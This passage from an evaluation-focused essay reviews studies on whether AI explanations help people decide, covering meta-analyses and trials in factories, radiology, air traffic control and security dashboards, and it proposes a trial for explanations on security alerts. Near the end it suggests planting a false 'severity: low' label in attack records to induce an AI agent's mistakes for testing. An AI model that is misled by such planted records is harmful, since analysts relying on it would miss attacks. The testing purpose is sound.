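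One likely reason for the reversal is that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Another is that readers can follow an argument about a verbal question step by step and find the flaw, but they have to translate a verbal explanation of a picture back into shapes. This evidence suggests that the best display for a SOC depends on the type of alert and on how reliable the model's probabilities are.

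A smaller study in the same paper repeats a pattern from the fraud trial. Twenty-seven students answered visual puzzles, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual performances. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

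When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two worked better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One cited experiment used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

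Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that included explanations and those that did not, and they suggest that researchers put less emphasis on studying explanations. The evidence does not justify that suggestion, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The analysis also groups explanations that anyone can check, such as a route through a maze, with ones that hardly anyone can check, such as a feature chart. The average effect could be near zero because some explanations help and others do harm.

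In a 2026 update by the same researchers, unlike in their earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers call the finding on explanations exploratory, and it has the same problem of comparing unlike experiments. The gains could also come from explanations that simply persuade people to agree with a stronger AI, as the heatmaps on hotel reviews seem to have done.

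### Security dashboards and air traffic control

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on security alerts. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, in rotating order.

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
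|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual, some with sliders | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The counterfactuals let people ask what would have changed the recommendation. They made people more accurate but also gave them more work. Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so all four displays could be worse than none. The paper also does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right, so readers cannot tell over-reliance from under-reliance. Its "trust calibration" measure is a score on a trust questionnaire. The score rose from 54 to 78 across the displays, which shows that people trusted the system more but not whether their trust matched its reliability.

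Chowdhury and Tanvir, whose simulated analysts are discussed earlier, proposed a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left it for future work because they lacked resources and ethics approval.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 experts and 10 students in a simulator. An algorithm proposed how to redirect aircraft that would otherwise pass too close to each other. One display showed only the proposed routes, and the other added a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with safe changes of course in green and dangerous ones in red. Participants' mental workload, measured by sensors on the scalp, was lower with the heatmap, and they were more willing to use the system.

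The study did not report whether the heatmap led to safer or faster decisions. A lower workload could mean that controllers understood the proposal more easily, or that they checked it less. In interviews, the experts favoured the display without the heatmap and warned that the heatmap could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Students were more open to both displays. Cartocci and colleagues regard their results as exploratory because of the small sample.

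### Trials in which explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that explanations can improve real work. It reports two preregistered, randomized experiments. In one, the available workers from one shift at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 US radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and half also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the score. Both groups saw the same scores, so only the heatmaps could explain a difference between them.

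| | Factory: score only | Factory: score and heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on defective and faultless items, or on X-rays with and without lesions. In the factory, heatmaps reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and workers took no longer to decide. With heatmaps, the workers' average balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's 95.6%.

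The heatmap showed factory workers where to look, and they could compare that spot with a picture of a faultless product within seconds. It therefore worked much like the route drawn through a maze. Unlike the fraud trial, neither experiment included meaningless heatmaps. But if the heatmaps had only made workers more likely to agree with the AI, they would have accepted more of its mistakes, and they accepted fewer.

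The radiologists improved for a different reason. They followed more of the AI's correct outputs but also accepted more of its wrong ones, 49% instead of 42%, so their overall gain depended on the AI being right most of the time. A shaded area on an X-ray may be harder to confirm than a missing component, since the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion. To get the factory's result, a SOC would probably do better with an explanation that points to a particular log entry than with one that needs expert interpretation.

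### A trial for a new alert explanation

Suppose a vendor's agent labels alerts "malicious" or "harmless" and now adds a written explanation with links to the records behind it. If the ideal decision-maker's calculation leaves room for improvement, a trial could compare four displays:

1. the alert and its records, without the agent
2. the same, with the agent's verdict and confidence
3. the same as the second, with filler text of the usual length containing true but irrelevant facts
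4. the same as the second, with the real explanation

The main comparison is between the second and fourth displays. The filler shows whether any text would have had the same effect, and the first display shows which mistakes analysts would have made without the agent.

Each analyst works through 100 different alerts with each display. Testers rotate the order, so that each display comes first, second, third and last equally often, and they begin with practice alerts and feedback. Analysts can close an alert, investigate it or pass it to a senior colleague, who then really investigates it, so that nobody has to assume the answer. As in the invented queue, 8% of the alerts are attacks. Testers use staged attacks and past alerts that they have reinvestigated. Each set of 100 has the following mixture:

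| | Attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's verdict is "malicious" | 6 | 6 |
| Agent's verdict is "harmless" | 2 | 86 |

Over-reliance means closing either of the 2 attacks that the agent missed, or investigating any of the 6 harmless alerts that it flagged. Under-reliance means closing an attack that the agent correctly flagged, or investigating a harmless alert that it correctly dismissed. Testers should report the rates of these four errors separately, and tell analysts in advance how often each type of verdict is right.

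The experiment should use real mistakes from the agent's past where possible, with the explanations it wrote at the time. If there are too few, testers can plant a false "severity: low" label in the record of an attack and keep the cases where the agent follows it. The agent then writes its own mistaken explanation, which is more realistic than one borrowed from another alert. The pool should include at least 30 different missed attacks, because results from two or three would mostly reflect those particular attacks.

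The main outcome is the total hours per 100 alerts, counting 1 hour for each investigation, 10 hours for each missed attack, and the time spent reading. If only missed attacks counted, an explanation that frightened analysts into investigating every alert would score well.

The acceptance rates in Bono's trial allow an initial estimate of the sample size. At those rates, analysts who see only the agent's verdicts would lose about 38 hours per 100 alerts, not counting reading time. A trial with 88 analysts, 22 for each order of displays, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a saving of a little over 4 hours, and a similar chance of detecting a fall from 46% to about 32% in the share of the agent's missed attacks that analysts also miss. These figures assume that decisions vary independently once each analyst's general habits cancel out, so testers should check the estimates with a pilot.

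At two minutes an alert, each analyst would need about 13 hours and the whole trial would take nearly 1,200 hours. Few SOCs could run such a trial alone, but a vendor could spread the work across its customers. A SOC with ten analysts would collect only 20 decisions per display on attacks the agent missed, so it could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a fall from 46% to about 10%.

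A trial like this also shows everyone the explanation. A SOC that adopts the explanations should keep recording how often analysts open them, because analysts at Sandia seldom opened theirs.
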